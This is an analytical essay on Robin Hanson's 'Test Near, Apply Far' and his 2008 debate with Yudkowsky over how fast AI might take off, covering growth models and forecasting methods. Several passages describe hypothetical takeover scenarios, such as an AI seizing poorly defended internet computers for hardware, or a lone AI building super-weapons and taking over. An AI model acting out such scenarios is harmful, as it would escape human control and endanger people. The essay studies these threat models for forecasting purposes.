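# Robin Hanson's "Test Near, Apply Far" and the forecasting of advanced AI

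## What Hanson's 2008 post says and why he wrote it

"Test Near, Apply Far" is a short blog post by the American economist Robin Hanson, dated 3 December 2008. Hanson says that people should first test new theories on matters they already know well, and rely on them elsewhere only if they prove useful there. He wrote the post during a public debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overpower the rest of the world.

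Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where most of the debate ran in November and December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a selection of the comments. Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University, trained first in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, and works on how to give a very powerful AI goals that would be good for people. They debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. Hanson counted this as a win of sorts, though he added that contrarians usually win such votes.

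### The dispute over takeoff

On 18 November 2008, in a post titled "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed what he believed he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. Both saw two ways it might be built. Programmers might write an AI by hand, using a few big insights and many small ones, or engineers might build an emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Hanson expected emulations first. He thought reasonable projections put them two to six decades away, while most older AI researchers believed that hand-coded AI would take many decades. Yudkowsky thought hand-coded AI was more likely to come first.

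They disagreed only modestly about that. They disagreed much more about the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1%. He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%, but this was Hanson's interpretation, not a figure Yudkowsky had worked out. Yudkowsky's reply was about credit. He pointed out that the British statistician I. J. Good had suggested long before that a smart machine might make itself smarter in a runaway loop.

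This idea came to be called "foom", meaning very fast growth in an AI's abilities, driven by the AI improving itself. A program that is good at designing AI redesigns itself, and the new version is better at the next redesign. Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the word for growth that is fast relative to the observer. He wrote that humanity is in a foom relative to the rest of the biosphere, but that it doesn't feel ridiculously fast to humans. Hanson usually described the scenario as taking a week or a few weeks. Yudkowsky replied that his argument would work just as well if it took two years.

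A local takeoff is a foom that happens inside one AI or one project and leaves the rest of the world behind. Most of the quarrel was about whether the takeoff would be local. Hanson expected machine intelligence to speed up the entire world economy, perhaps enormously, but he doubted that one team would get the speed-up to itself. Years later, in a passage of his book *The Age of Em* that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser has quoted, he told the local version as a melodrama in which a lone genius builds a genius AI, which hides in a villain's lair, invents super-weapons and takes over. One reason he didn't believe it was that in sixty years of AI research, a system's high-level design had mattered only modestly to its performance.

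Hanson based his own picture of a fast but shared takeoff on brain emulations. He supposed that dozens of groups would join the race once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and that news of the first working emulation would then draw in vast investment. Since he couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, he thought rivals could catch up quickly, and he found it hard to see how the leader could stay much more than a year ahead. Shulman objected that the leading team could scan a few experts who shared its aims and run millions of copies of them, giving it a workforce more united than any cartel in history. Hanson replied that even twins fight, and that for-profit projects would choose whom to scan based on sanity and earning power.

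### The post of 3 December

Hanson thought the two probabilities reflected a disagreement about abstractions. By an abstraction he meant a description that keeps some features and ignores the rest, so that different cases can be compared. His example, in a post of 19 November, was a hammer. Someone who wants to know how hard it hits can ignore its colour and look at its length, the mass of its head and the energy lost in recoil. Someone packing a tool kit needs to know its volume and weight. Someone hanging it on a wall as decoration cares about its texture and colour, and might sensibly compare it with a mask, though that comparison would be silly for the person packing the tool kit. Hanson concluded that no feature is deep or shallow in itself, and that an abstraction should be judged by whether it gives useful insight for the purpose at hand.

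Hanson took his abstractions for analyzing machine intelligence mainly from economists who study growth. He complained that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions of his own, which no wider community of analysts had adopted or shown to work on a range of events.

On 2 December, Yudkowsky published "Hard Takeoff", his fullest statement of the takeoff scenario so far. One passage describes an AI that needs another fifty years to make the changes to itself that it has already planned. It then takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet, which gives it thousands of times as much hardware. Each improvement now has a larger effect than before, and slow progress may become a "foom", or rapid runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected a further jump when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. He made only qualitative predictions because he expected too many jumps and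 bottlenecks for any model to capture.

Hanson published "Test Near, Apply Far" the next day. It has five paragraphs and mentions neither Yudkowsky nor AI.

Hanson starts with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. He had worked on such markets for years, and companies often asked him whether they could forecast topics in the distant future. He told them they could, but that such topics were poorly suited to settling doubts about the method. For that he wanted questions that produce many similar forecasts over a short time, and that people are also forecasting by other methods. A company with one market on the state of its industry in thirty years will wait thirty years for a single result, and may then be unable to tell skill from luck. If it runs fifty markets on next quarter's sales, and its sales staff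 forecast the same figures, it will soon know whether the markets or the staff forecast better.

Hanson's second example is a hypothetical account of the mental processes that let Newton and Einstein make their great leaps. He would want to look for more common kinds of insight to which that account, or a related one, also applies. An account that fits only a few extreme geniuses is much harder to explore, because so little is known about them.

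Then he turns to astronomy. Observers seem to see vast voids in the distant universe, and a theorist might propose that a new kind of matter fills them. Hanson would ask where nearby one could find or make that matter. He would not have much confidence in applying the theory to the voids until someone had tested it against local data.

Hanson concludes from these cases that new mechanisms, theories and abstractions need vetting because they are far too easy to invent. Vetting is easiest where people know a lot, he argues, so when they must deal with something they know little about, they have hardly any choice but to use ideas that have worked on familiar subjects. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he writes. To pass his test, an abstraction must yield insight that other abstractions don't easily give, not just offer a way to divide up the world.

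In the post, "near" and "far" describe how much people know about something, not how soon it will happen. Newton, who died in 1727, is far because minds like his are so rare. The cosmic voids are far in the ordinary spatial sense, and only the prediction markets involve distance in time. Hanson had been thinking about distance in this loose way for at least a week. On 26 November he had written about an article in *Science* by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yacov Trope, who treat remoteness in space, time, social relations and likelihood as versions of one psychological distance. They report, for instance, that students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to take place later. Hanson took such findings as a warning that people rely too much on theories and loose abstractions when they think about distant futures.

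The rule allows forecasts about far things. Hanson made many himself, including the emulation scenario, and with "Apply Far" he encourages readers to do the same. The rule restricts the tools a forecaster may use.

The post does not discuss AI takeoff, but its date and the posts around it connect it to the subject. In 2008, self-improving AI was about as "far", in Hanson's sense, as a subject can be, and Hanson had been saying for two weeks that Yudkowsky approached it with concepts of his own invention. Yudkowsky certainly took the post as aimed at him, since he quoted it at the head of his own post the next day and disputed it. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint beneath that reply, Hanson makes the link himself, repeating the words "test near, apply far" and complaining that Yudkowsky mainly asks readers to believe new theories that nobody has vetted.

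### Douglas Engelbart's team

Hanson had put an idea of this kind to a near test three weeks before he stated the rule. On 12 November he asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has picked a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them over many rounds, keep the best results in-house, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

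The next day he named the real person who he thought had come closest to trying it. Douglas Engelbart was an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and then led a skilled team on that plan for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but he understood earlier than almost anyone what the most powerful invention of his century could do, and he meant his tools to help make better tools. Hanson reasoned that if a head start on a self-improving technology is enough for dominance, this team should have gone a long way.

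Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. The team's tools did not seem to have made its members radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have fared much better if he had travelled forward in time and watched a demonstration of modern software. Hanson's reason was that most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He then asked why, if the UberTool plan is not reasonable, it is reasonable to fear that a small team of AIs, or a single AI, will improve itself and take over the world.

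Yudkowsky found the comparison of a computer mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", but he answered it in detail on 25 and 26 November. He borrowed a quantity from nuclear physics, *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission in a pile of uranium sets off. Improvements to a tool can set off further improvements in the same way, but the chain dies out if *k* is below 1. His example was an optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run and also makes it faster. Suppose engineers run the compiler on its own code and it becomes 20% faster. On generous assumptions, the extra speed lets it find a few more savings on the next pass, for a total gain of 24%, then 24.8%. The gains form the series 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + …, which adds up to 0.25, so the compiler never becomes more than 25% faster, however many times they repeat the process.

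In Yudkowsky's view, Engelbart's tools had a low *k* because they didn't help with most of the work. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting text is better than retyping it. But if he overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing comes from using a typewriter, an expected gain of 20% shrinks to 2%. The hard part is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which a mouse doesn't help with.

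Most of the progress a team uses comes from outside its laboratory, which reduces the gain further. If a team makes a share *s* of the technical progress it uses, and its private tools boost its own work by *g*, its overall progress speeds up by only *s* × *g*. Yudkowsky's example was a team that makes 1% of the progress it uses and becomes 50% more productive, for an overall gain of 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, or half a percent. He thought a gain that small would be lost in the noise, since companies and universities routinely tolerate obstacles that keep their scientists more than 10% below their potential. He wrote that the result would be different if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the thinking that outsiders now do. "We would have had a situation on our hands", he wrote, if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

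Hanson was unconvinced. Yudkowsky had suggested in passing that a computer gives its user an advantage of perhaps 10%. Hanson asked whether he believed that of an office worker with modern software, compared with one using the tools of 1950. He also asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as "recursive", when many innovations make later innovations easier. Yudkowsky answered that office work was irrelevant because he was counting only the gains that go back into making better tools.

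Hanson's and Yudkowsky's explanations of Engelbart's failure are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both attributed much of it to how much of the necessary work happened outside his laboratory. Hanson thought innovation generally works this way, and he expected AI projects to depend on outsiders too. Yudkowsky thought this was true of tools that need people to use and improve them. In his scenario, an AI does the engineers' thinking itself, so *s* rises from 1% towards 100% and nearly all of a 50% gain is available for the next round. Engelbart's history is therefore good evidence against a takeoff by a team that still gets most of its progress from the rest of the world, but much weaker evidence about an AI that doesn't.

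## The argument for the rule and the objections to it

Hanson never set out his case as a numbered argument, but his post rests on four claims:

1. People can invent new abstractions very easily, so having one to offer counts for almost nothing.
2. Only vetting separates the useful ones from the rest. To vet an abstraction is to try it on known cases, against rival abstractions and data, and see whether it gives useful insight.
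3. Vetting is easiest near.
4. Abstractions that have worked near are the best guide anyone has to the far.

Two weeks before Hanson's post, Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *The Weak Inside View* that some events are too new for past cases to guide a forecast. He was wary of untested ideas too, and wrote on 8 December that "unvetted abstractions go kerplooie". But he doubted that concepts that had worked on familiar subjects were the best ones for thinking about an AI that redesigns itself. He also doubted that Hanson followed his own rule.

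### Does distance distort thinking?

The claim that vetting is easiest near rests mostly on the fact that near subjects produce more results, and produce them sooner. Hanson also distrusted ideas about far things for a psychological reason. In "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", his post on Liberman and Trope's article, he wrote that their findings had "stunning implications". He predicted that people thinking about distant futures will be too confident, dwell on unlikely global events and neglect whether their plans are feasible. He also predicted that they will tend to see history as leading to a worldwide conflict with an alien enemy, and to overlook the prospect of trillions of quirky creatures mostly getting along.

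Hanson granted that a bias towards a picture of the future doesn't make the picture false, but Yudkowsky thought he had still made the mistake of reversing the bias. If people are prone to imagine a future with nine particular features, it follows only that they neglect futures lacking at least one of them, not that the real future will lack all nine.

The evidence for the psychology behind the rule has since weakened. According to Liberman and Trope's construal-level theory, people think more abstractly about things at a greater psychological distance. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants read a list of actions and chose whether to describe each by its purpose or, more concretely, by how to do it. Those who imagined the actions happening next year chose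 on average only 0.32 more abstract descriptions, out of 19, than those who imagined them happening tomorrow. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in Liberman and Trope's original 1998 experiment. The effects of spatial distance and likelihood were too small to distinguish from zero. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this disappeared once the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions often sounding more positive.

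A published commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defends the theory. It attributes the failure to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations of distance, and reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that both find an effect of time. Inattention is probably not the main explanation, because the estimates barely changed when Calderon and colleagues excluded the roughly 17% of participants who had failed a comprehension check. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) also counts against the theory. For that project, researchers repeated 20 randomly selected studies with two and a half times as many participants, and 19 failed to replicate.

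So time may affect how abstractly people think, but probably only slightly. Calderon and colleagues did not test whether distance makes people overconfident, which matters more to Hanson's argument. Hanson can defend his rule without the psychology, since near subjects supply more data however people think about them. But he loses one reason to suspect that Yudkowsky's scenario was dramatic because its subject was remote.

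### Events without precedent

In a comment under "Test Near, Apply Far", Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions that someone could have tested before humans existed. He also asked whether the rule would have helped anyone foresee that year's financial crisis. Hanson replied that it was very hard to say what evidence hypothetical observers before humans would have had, and conceded that some of them might well not have had enough to do a decent job. In the printed reply, he did not answer the question about the crisis.

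The concession is serious because a takeoff might be another event of that kind. Observers of the Earth before humans could have had excellent, well-vetted ideas about how species spread and compete, and still have had no inkling of factories. They also could not have told from those ideas that the ideas were about to stop working.

But the example is awkward for Yudkowsky too. In a post about the origin of life, he imagined a spirit that had watched nothing but stars and rocks for billions of years and then saw the first molecule that copied itself. He admitted that in its place he might have expected the molecule to spread no further than its tidal pool. If no method would have worked, the case shows that some events are very hard to foresee, not that new concepts do better than old ones.

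Yudkowsky's more promising answer was that people can sometimes predict a new whole from familiar parts. One person might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people who drank it. Another might never have seen a poisoning, but know enough about organic molecules to work out that the poison will disrupt the junction between Socrates's nerves and muscles. Similarly, Yudkowsky wrote, causal reasoning can apply to things unlike anything in history if they are new arrangements of sufficiently similar parts.

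This is closer to Hanson's rule than either man acknowledged. The second person takes chemistry that many people have tested on many other molecules and applies it to a case nobody has seen, which is testing near and applying far, with the tests done on the parts. But Yudkowsky had no equivalent of chemistry for minds. His central notion was "optimization", the ability of a process to hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. It was one of the abstractions Hanson had complained were untested.

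### Several theories for one set of facts

Yudkowsky's reply of 4 December, "Underconstrained Abstractions", objects instead that several theories often fit the known data equally well, so a forecaster cannot tell from their success in near cases which one to apply to far cases.

Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the long exponential rise in computing power. This rise can be treated as a function of calendar time, of investment, or of how hard and how fast human researchers think. The investment version supposes that spending on factories and research grew even faster than computing power, so that each extra dollar bought less. All three versions fit the record, because investment grew over those decades while researchers' brains ran at their usual speed. Their predictions differ once researchers start to run on the chips they design. Someone who extrapolates by the calendar then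 expects the same pace, while someone who counts researchers' thinking expects progress to speed up. Yudkowsky found the calendar version sillier than a financial model that gives its users no way to ask what happens if house prices fall.

He made the same point about endogenous growth models, in which technical progress results from activity inside the economy, such as research or practice. Some of the founding papers describe new ideas as combinations of old ones. If *N* ideas are combined three at a time, there are *N*!/(3!(*N*−3)!) combinations, which is 161,700 for a hundred ideas and more than 166 million for a thousand. But the economists use only the conclusion that there are far more ideas than people to explore them. Any other account with a surplus of ideas would fit the data just as well, so a good fit is no evidence that ideas arise by combination.

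People also have leeway in how they apply a theory. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec carefully estimated how much computing power a human brain uses. Yudkowsky complained that Moravec spent much less time on whether an AI would need the same amount, or whether AI's arrival should be dated to the first computer that powerful. By Moravec's calculations, AI should have existed by about 2008, and the supercomputers of that year were more powerful than he had expected.

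Hanson asked whether he was meant to conclude that growth economics was useless as a source of abstractions or that Yudkowsky's abstractions were just as good. He also objected that "verify" was a very high standard, and that he had asked only that people "vet and validate". Yudkowsky had argued that natural selection did not hit diminishing returns on its way to human intelligence, since a human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's and selection on brain genes had not been vastly stronger in the human line. Hanson thought the factor of four was "far from sufficient" to show this.

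That last criticism seems fair, and it illustrates how vetting can eliminate theories that fail on known cases. The distinction between vetting and verifying helps Hanson's argument less, because a lower standard leaves a forecaster with more theories to choose between. The forecaster can't use vetting to choose between theories that differ only under conditions nobody has yet observed, such as having researchers who run on their own chips.

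### Who decides what counts as vetted

Hanson's example of the approach he favoured was his unpublished 1998 paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", which adapts a simple growth model to an economy with computer-based workers. Yudkowsky read it and was unimpressed, saying it did not even mention the possibility of minds that think faster than humans. He asked how many new assumptions a modeller may add to a standard equation before it becomes an unvetted abstraction, and asked Hanson to "say it aloud for all to hear" if he had a criterion. Yudkowsky worried that without one, people would apply the rule selectively, to models whose conclusions they disliked.

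Hanson answered that he had started from the simplest standard model of endogenous growth, "learning by doing", in which productivity rises with practice. Economists normally start with a single quantity of labour that combines the number of workers, how long they work and how fast they think. Yudkowsky objected that these are not interchangeable. Ten thousand researchers working for one year, he argued, cannot do what a hundred can do in a hundred years, because each generation of scientists builds on the best ideas of the last. Hanson allowed that a model might reasonably treat research labour differently.

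On 8 December Yudkowsky returned to the question with his own model, in which researchers run on the computers they improve. He asked readers to set aside the conclusions and judge which of the two models had been better tested against experience. He thought Hanson's could at best tie. Hanson replied that most readers were in no position to judge, and that the people to ask were the thousands of specialists who had spent decades vetting models of how whole systems grow.

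Yudkowsky called this an appeal to authority and asked for evidence instead. He wanted to know which pieces the specialists had vetted, and with what data. Their professional experience was entirely with humans, so he expected their standards to work only for humans. He had also pointed out that financial models that did not allow house prices to fall were once standard in their industry. He and Hanson discussed asking Garrett Jones, a colleague of Hanson's who worked on intelligence and growth. The printed exchange ends with Hanson offering to forward Jones's answer by email.

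Hanson answered the charge that economics is too human by remarking that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or people. Economists often assume agents who live forever, know everything and make no mistakes, and critics usually complain that such models aren't human enough.

It's reasonable to give weight to specialists, who know which simplifications have caused trouble before. But they have vetted learning by doing only as an account of human economies. They couldn't have vetted Hanson's extension of it to machine workers, because every far application adds at least one assumption that nobody has tested. The rule is therefore a matter of degree, and a forecaster should add as few new assumptions as possible and identify them. Hanson never said how many are too many, so he did not meet Yudkowsky's demand on this point.

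### Reference class tennis

In June 2012 Yudkowsky gave the name "reference class tennis" to a kind of argument that he thought went nowhere, in which each side insists that advanced AI belongs with its favourite set of past cases and predicts that it will turn out as they did. The technologist Perry Metzger compared AI to natural selection, "red in tooth and claw", and the futurist Ray Kurzweil compared it to everything that improves at the pace of Moore's law. Yudkowsky said that Hanson's "one true analogy" was to the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky preferred his conversations with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which they would suppose that people took a particular step and then discuss how it would work.

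Hanson replied in February 2013, in "Foom Debate, Again". He denied believing in one true analogy or in any hidden law that makes great changes alike. He used past jumps in growth as a "useful, if weak" starting point. In November 2008 he had already put the chance that the earlier pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half, so this was not a retreat under pressure.

Hanson then restated the rule more carefully. He said a forecaster should read widely in the research on economic growth, both formal models and their applications to particular cases, and collect what people have found to speed up or slow growth. The forecaster can then use categories from that work to ask how a new scenario resembles older ones and which of its parts are central. Hanson allowed that a new problem may well need some new concepts, but said adding them "is hardly the same as largely ignoring old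 concepts".

The 2008 post came close to a ban, but the 2013 version states a preference, which is much easier to defend. It also gives people playing reference class tennis something to argue about besides taste, since they can ask which comparisons have helped researchers with related problems. But it doesn't settle their disputes. Evolutionary biologists have vetted their ideas at least as thoroughly as growth economists, so Metzger could also claim to be following the rule. Hanson chose economics because he thought it came closest to dealing with broad growth in what a system can do. Yudkowsky had already answered this in November 2008, arguing that a person must have some view of what causes what to decide that AI belongs in a group with farming and industry.

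### Yudkowsky's alternatives

Yudkowsky did not claim to have a universal replacement for the rule. He sorted forecasting problems by what people know about them. Engineers understand every part of a moon rocket precisely, so they can calculate its path before anyone has launched one. People planning a familiar kind of project are usually too optimistic, and they do better to look up how similar projects turned out, a method called the "outside view". When the underlying causes change, he thought, the outside view fails because people end up arguing over which past cases are similar. That leaves the "weak inside view", which means reasoning about causes but drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support heavily favors one side.

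His example was a world in which engineers think a million times faster. He would say that progress in computing ought to speed up, however steady Moore's law had been, because human thought was one of the main things driving it. He would not predict a new doubling time for computing power, or even that growth would stay exponential.

The conclusion that "things should speed up" is hard to dispute, and Hanson could accept it because he expected a great speed-up himself. But it doesn't settle whether a takeoff would be local. The method also lacks a track record. Yudkowsky wondered how it had fared when it had conflicted with simple extrapolation in the past, and couldn't think of a case.

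To avoid relying on one line of reasoning, Yudkowsky used disjunctive arguments, in which any one of several reasons would be enough. Computers might take over the research that improves computers, the step from chimpanzee to human might show that small changes in brain design bring huge gains, or an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware. If three such reasons were independent and each had a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But these reasons are not independent, because each leads to a local takeoff only if the gains stay inside one AI. If that has only a 30% chance, adding more reasons cannot raise the total above 30%.

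He also relied on what he called antipredictions. These sound startling but, on his account, come merely from not favouring the small range of possibilities that people find familiar. For example, a man asked about his odds in a new lottery said they were fifty-fifty, since he'd either win or not. "You won't win" sounds like a bold forecast to him, but it only reflects the millions of other combinations.

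Yudkowsky applied this to the speed of a takeoff. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and somewhat less than 10¹⁹ in a century. He argued that the range between a week and a century is narrow on a logarithmic scale that runs from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe. He concluded that an AI that fooms at all will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century, and that if it takes more than a century, a faster one will overtake it.

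He called this "a pretty naive version", and its serious weakness is that nothing makes every power of ten equally likely for a takeoff. Counting combinations works for a lottery because each one is equally likely to be drawn. Human engineers, who would build and supply the first such AI, also work on a scale of months and years. Hanson made a related reply on 4 December, using the example of a company whose analysts have tried many models of demand for its product. In nearly all of them, demand grows either much slower or much faster than the interest rate, and in the fast ones a million-dollar investment soon earns billions. Investors would still be right to be doubtful, because very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions. Yudkowsky pointed out that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, do take off. Hanson agreed that explosions happen, but said that finding models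 which contain one "says little about if it will actually happen".

### Today's AI systems as evidence about later ones

People who study AI risk now have language models, a near subject that Hanson and Yudkowsky lacked, but they disagree about how far these models can guide them. The sceptical blog post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that people who extend findings about language models to superintelligence assume, often without noticing, that the two work alike. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI able to do roughly the full range of human mental work.) Nobody would study the hand-written computer opponents in shooting games of about 2000 and claim to have learned how a language model works inside, though both are called "AI".

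Readers replied that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about far more capable systems, but that calling it "nearly no data" goes too far. The comparison with game opponents works because programmers wrote those by hand, so they have almost nothing relevant in common with language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. A future system might share a great deal with today's models, including the way its developers train it. What researchers have learned about the effects of that training would then be a reasonable starting point, though it would be less useful the more differently developers built the new system.

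## What past growth can and cannot show about self-improving AI

By the time Hanson told forecasters to start from the economics of growth, he had been doing so for ten years. He had fitted curves to two million years of economic history and adapted a textbook growth model to an economy with intelligent machines. Both exercises pointed to growth far faster than today's.

### Hanson's growth modes

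In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) described history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. In the May 2000 revision, he used 54 estimates of total world production. Nobody recorded production for most of history, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population, since most people lived close to subsistence.

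Hanson fitted these figures in two ways. One adds together four curves, each growing at a steady rate. The other, which he preferred, combines three and lets each transition be sudden or gradual.

| Period | Doubling time, three curves | Doubling time, four curves |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | – | 58 years |
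| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next, if an earlier jump repeats | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 2.6 weeks to 4 years |

In the three-curve version, the change from farming to industry cut the doubling time from 909 years to 6.3 years, a factor of about 144. Another cut of that size would reduce it to 16 days. During the debate, Hanson guessed it would be a week to a month. In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects the next change to come within a century or so and to take no more than five years.

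The two versions of Hanson's model fit past growth about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, but their forecasts for the next doubling time range from nine days to four years. The model therefore has the problem Yudkowsky raised in "Underconstrained Abstractions".

Hanson tested both versions by refitting them to the data up to 1900. The four-curve version forecast 35-fold economic growth over the twentieth century, and the actual figure was 37-fold. The version he preferred forecast only 22-fold growth, because it put the full arrival of the industrial mode forty years later than the fit to the complete data did. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was almost right, so Hanson concluded that the model was better at predicting growth rates than dates.

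Few takeoff forecasts have had even that much testing. But industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the test shows only that the model can follow a transition that has already begun. The forecast of another transition is based on three earlier jumps, one of which comes from comparing the growth of animal brains with the spread of human hunters.

Other people read the same history as one continuous acceleration. Hanson had tried a single curve of that kind, but it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%, and implied infinite production in 2004. A later analysis published by Open Philanthropy defends the continuous reading and treats slowdowns as pauses that have each ended in a burst of innovation. Growth could speed up enormously on either reading, but neither curve shows whether one AI project would get the gains. On separate grounds, Hanson expected the next jump to be worldwide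 unless the barriers to sharing information resembled the one between humans and chimpanzees more than those that slowed the spread of farming and industry.

### Machine workers in a textbook model

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what Hanson's paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* contained. Yudkowsky said it took Moore's law as given. Hanson answered that he had used learning by doing to explain the progress of computers within the model. Each was right about part of the paper. Its main models assume that computer prices keep falling. A short section of variations makes the fall result from experience, and then the paper returns to the assumption.

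The main calculation gives each input a weight, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Hanson set the weights at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. He let the human population grow by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, and he let computer prices halve every two years, a fall of about 34.7% a year at a continuous rate. Growth before intelligent machines is then

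(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3% a year.

Once machines can do any human job, labour gets cheaper as fast as computers do, so its weight of 0.25 moves over to join the 0.02:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45% a year.

The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The denominator shrinks because people can use the extra output to build more machine workers, but not more human ones.

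In the learning-by-doing variation, general technology improves as the economy's cumulative output grows, and computers get cheaper as cumulative computer use grows. Hanson chose the strength of both effects to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. He then shifted a little of labour's weight from humans to machines. Lowering the human weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24, the model had no steady growth rate, and growth kept accelerating.

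Hanson explained his preference for the tamer version in an October 1998 email, *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. He wrote that models in which progress arises within the economy can produce a wider range of growth rates, and that economists agree less about how to build them. His choice was sensible for a paper with startling conclusions. But it weakens his position in 2008, because the standard model he then presented as vetted explodes when machines take over one twenty-fifth of labour's weight. This explosion occurs across the whole economy rather than in one laboratory, so it supports Hanson's view of locality but Yudkowsky's view of acceleration.

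### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky set out his rival model on 5 December 2008, in a post called "Sustained Strong Recursion". He began with a man who buys a bond and spends the interest. The man's income rises once and then stays level, but it would grow exponentially if he reinvested the interest. Yudkowsky compared chip engineers who merely use computers to the man who spends his interest. He guessed that if someone gave Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, the doubling time of computing power might fall from eighteen months to seventeen.

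He then supposed that the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they design. Let *y* be the speed of the chips, starting at 1. With human engineers, progress follows

dy/dt = g·y,

and a doubling time of 18 months gives *g* = ln 2/1.5, or about 0.46 a year. Engineers who think at speed *y* fit *y* years of thinking into each calendar year, so everything happens *y* times as fast:

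dy/dt = g·y².

The solution is *y* = 1/(1 − *g*·*t*), where *y* is speed. The first doubling takes 13 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so speed grows without limit within 1/*g*, or about 2.2 years. Yudkowsky wrote the equation as d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which is the same model, except that *y* is the engineers' accumulated thinking time and the units make *g* equal 1.

He didn't believe in the infinity, since physics limits computation, and he called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He also thought it left out the most interesting possibility, that minds could become smarter as well as faster. But he showed that the scenario could survive setbacks. If chip design stalls until the engineers have put in ten years of thought, and they already think 64 times as fast as people, the stall lasts about eight weeks for everyone else.

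Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it omitted things that even the simplest growth models include. The day before, in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", he had warned about models that explode, and that warning applied here too. In the same post he pointed out that loops of mutual improvement are common. Better transport allows larger markets, which allow more specialized firms, and some of those firms improve transport, without causing explosive growth. Yudkowsky asked what would cause diminishing returns inside a single mind, which has no taxes or office politics. Hanson answered that people make the easiest improvements first, and he saw no reason a mind would be different.

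### What steady growth leaves open

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that has room for both arguments:

dA/dt = k·L^λ·A^(1−β).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is research input and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above 0 if each advance makes the next one harder, as in Hanson's point about low-hanging fruit. Yudkowsky's chip model is the case where λ is 1, β is 0 and research input equals the speed of the chips.

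*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research. Hanson's rule works here as he intended, since data from familiar cases count against the simplest model of an explosion, in which progress doesn't get harder. An explosion is still possible in models where the feedback from self-improvement outweighs the growing difficulty.

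To see when it does, divide both sides by *A*. The growth rate of technology is then k·L^λ·A^(−β). It stays steady only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which means that λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. Rearranging gives the returns to research:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A)/(growth rate of L).

Suppose AI does all the research, and better software lets a laboratory run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips. Then *L* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as technology improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is greater than 1.

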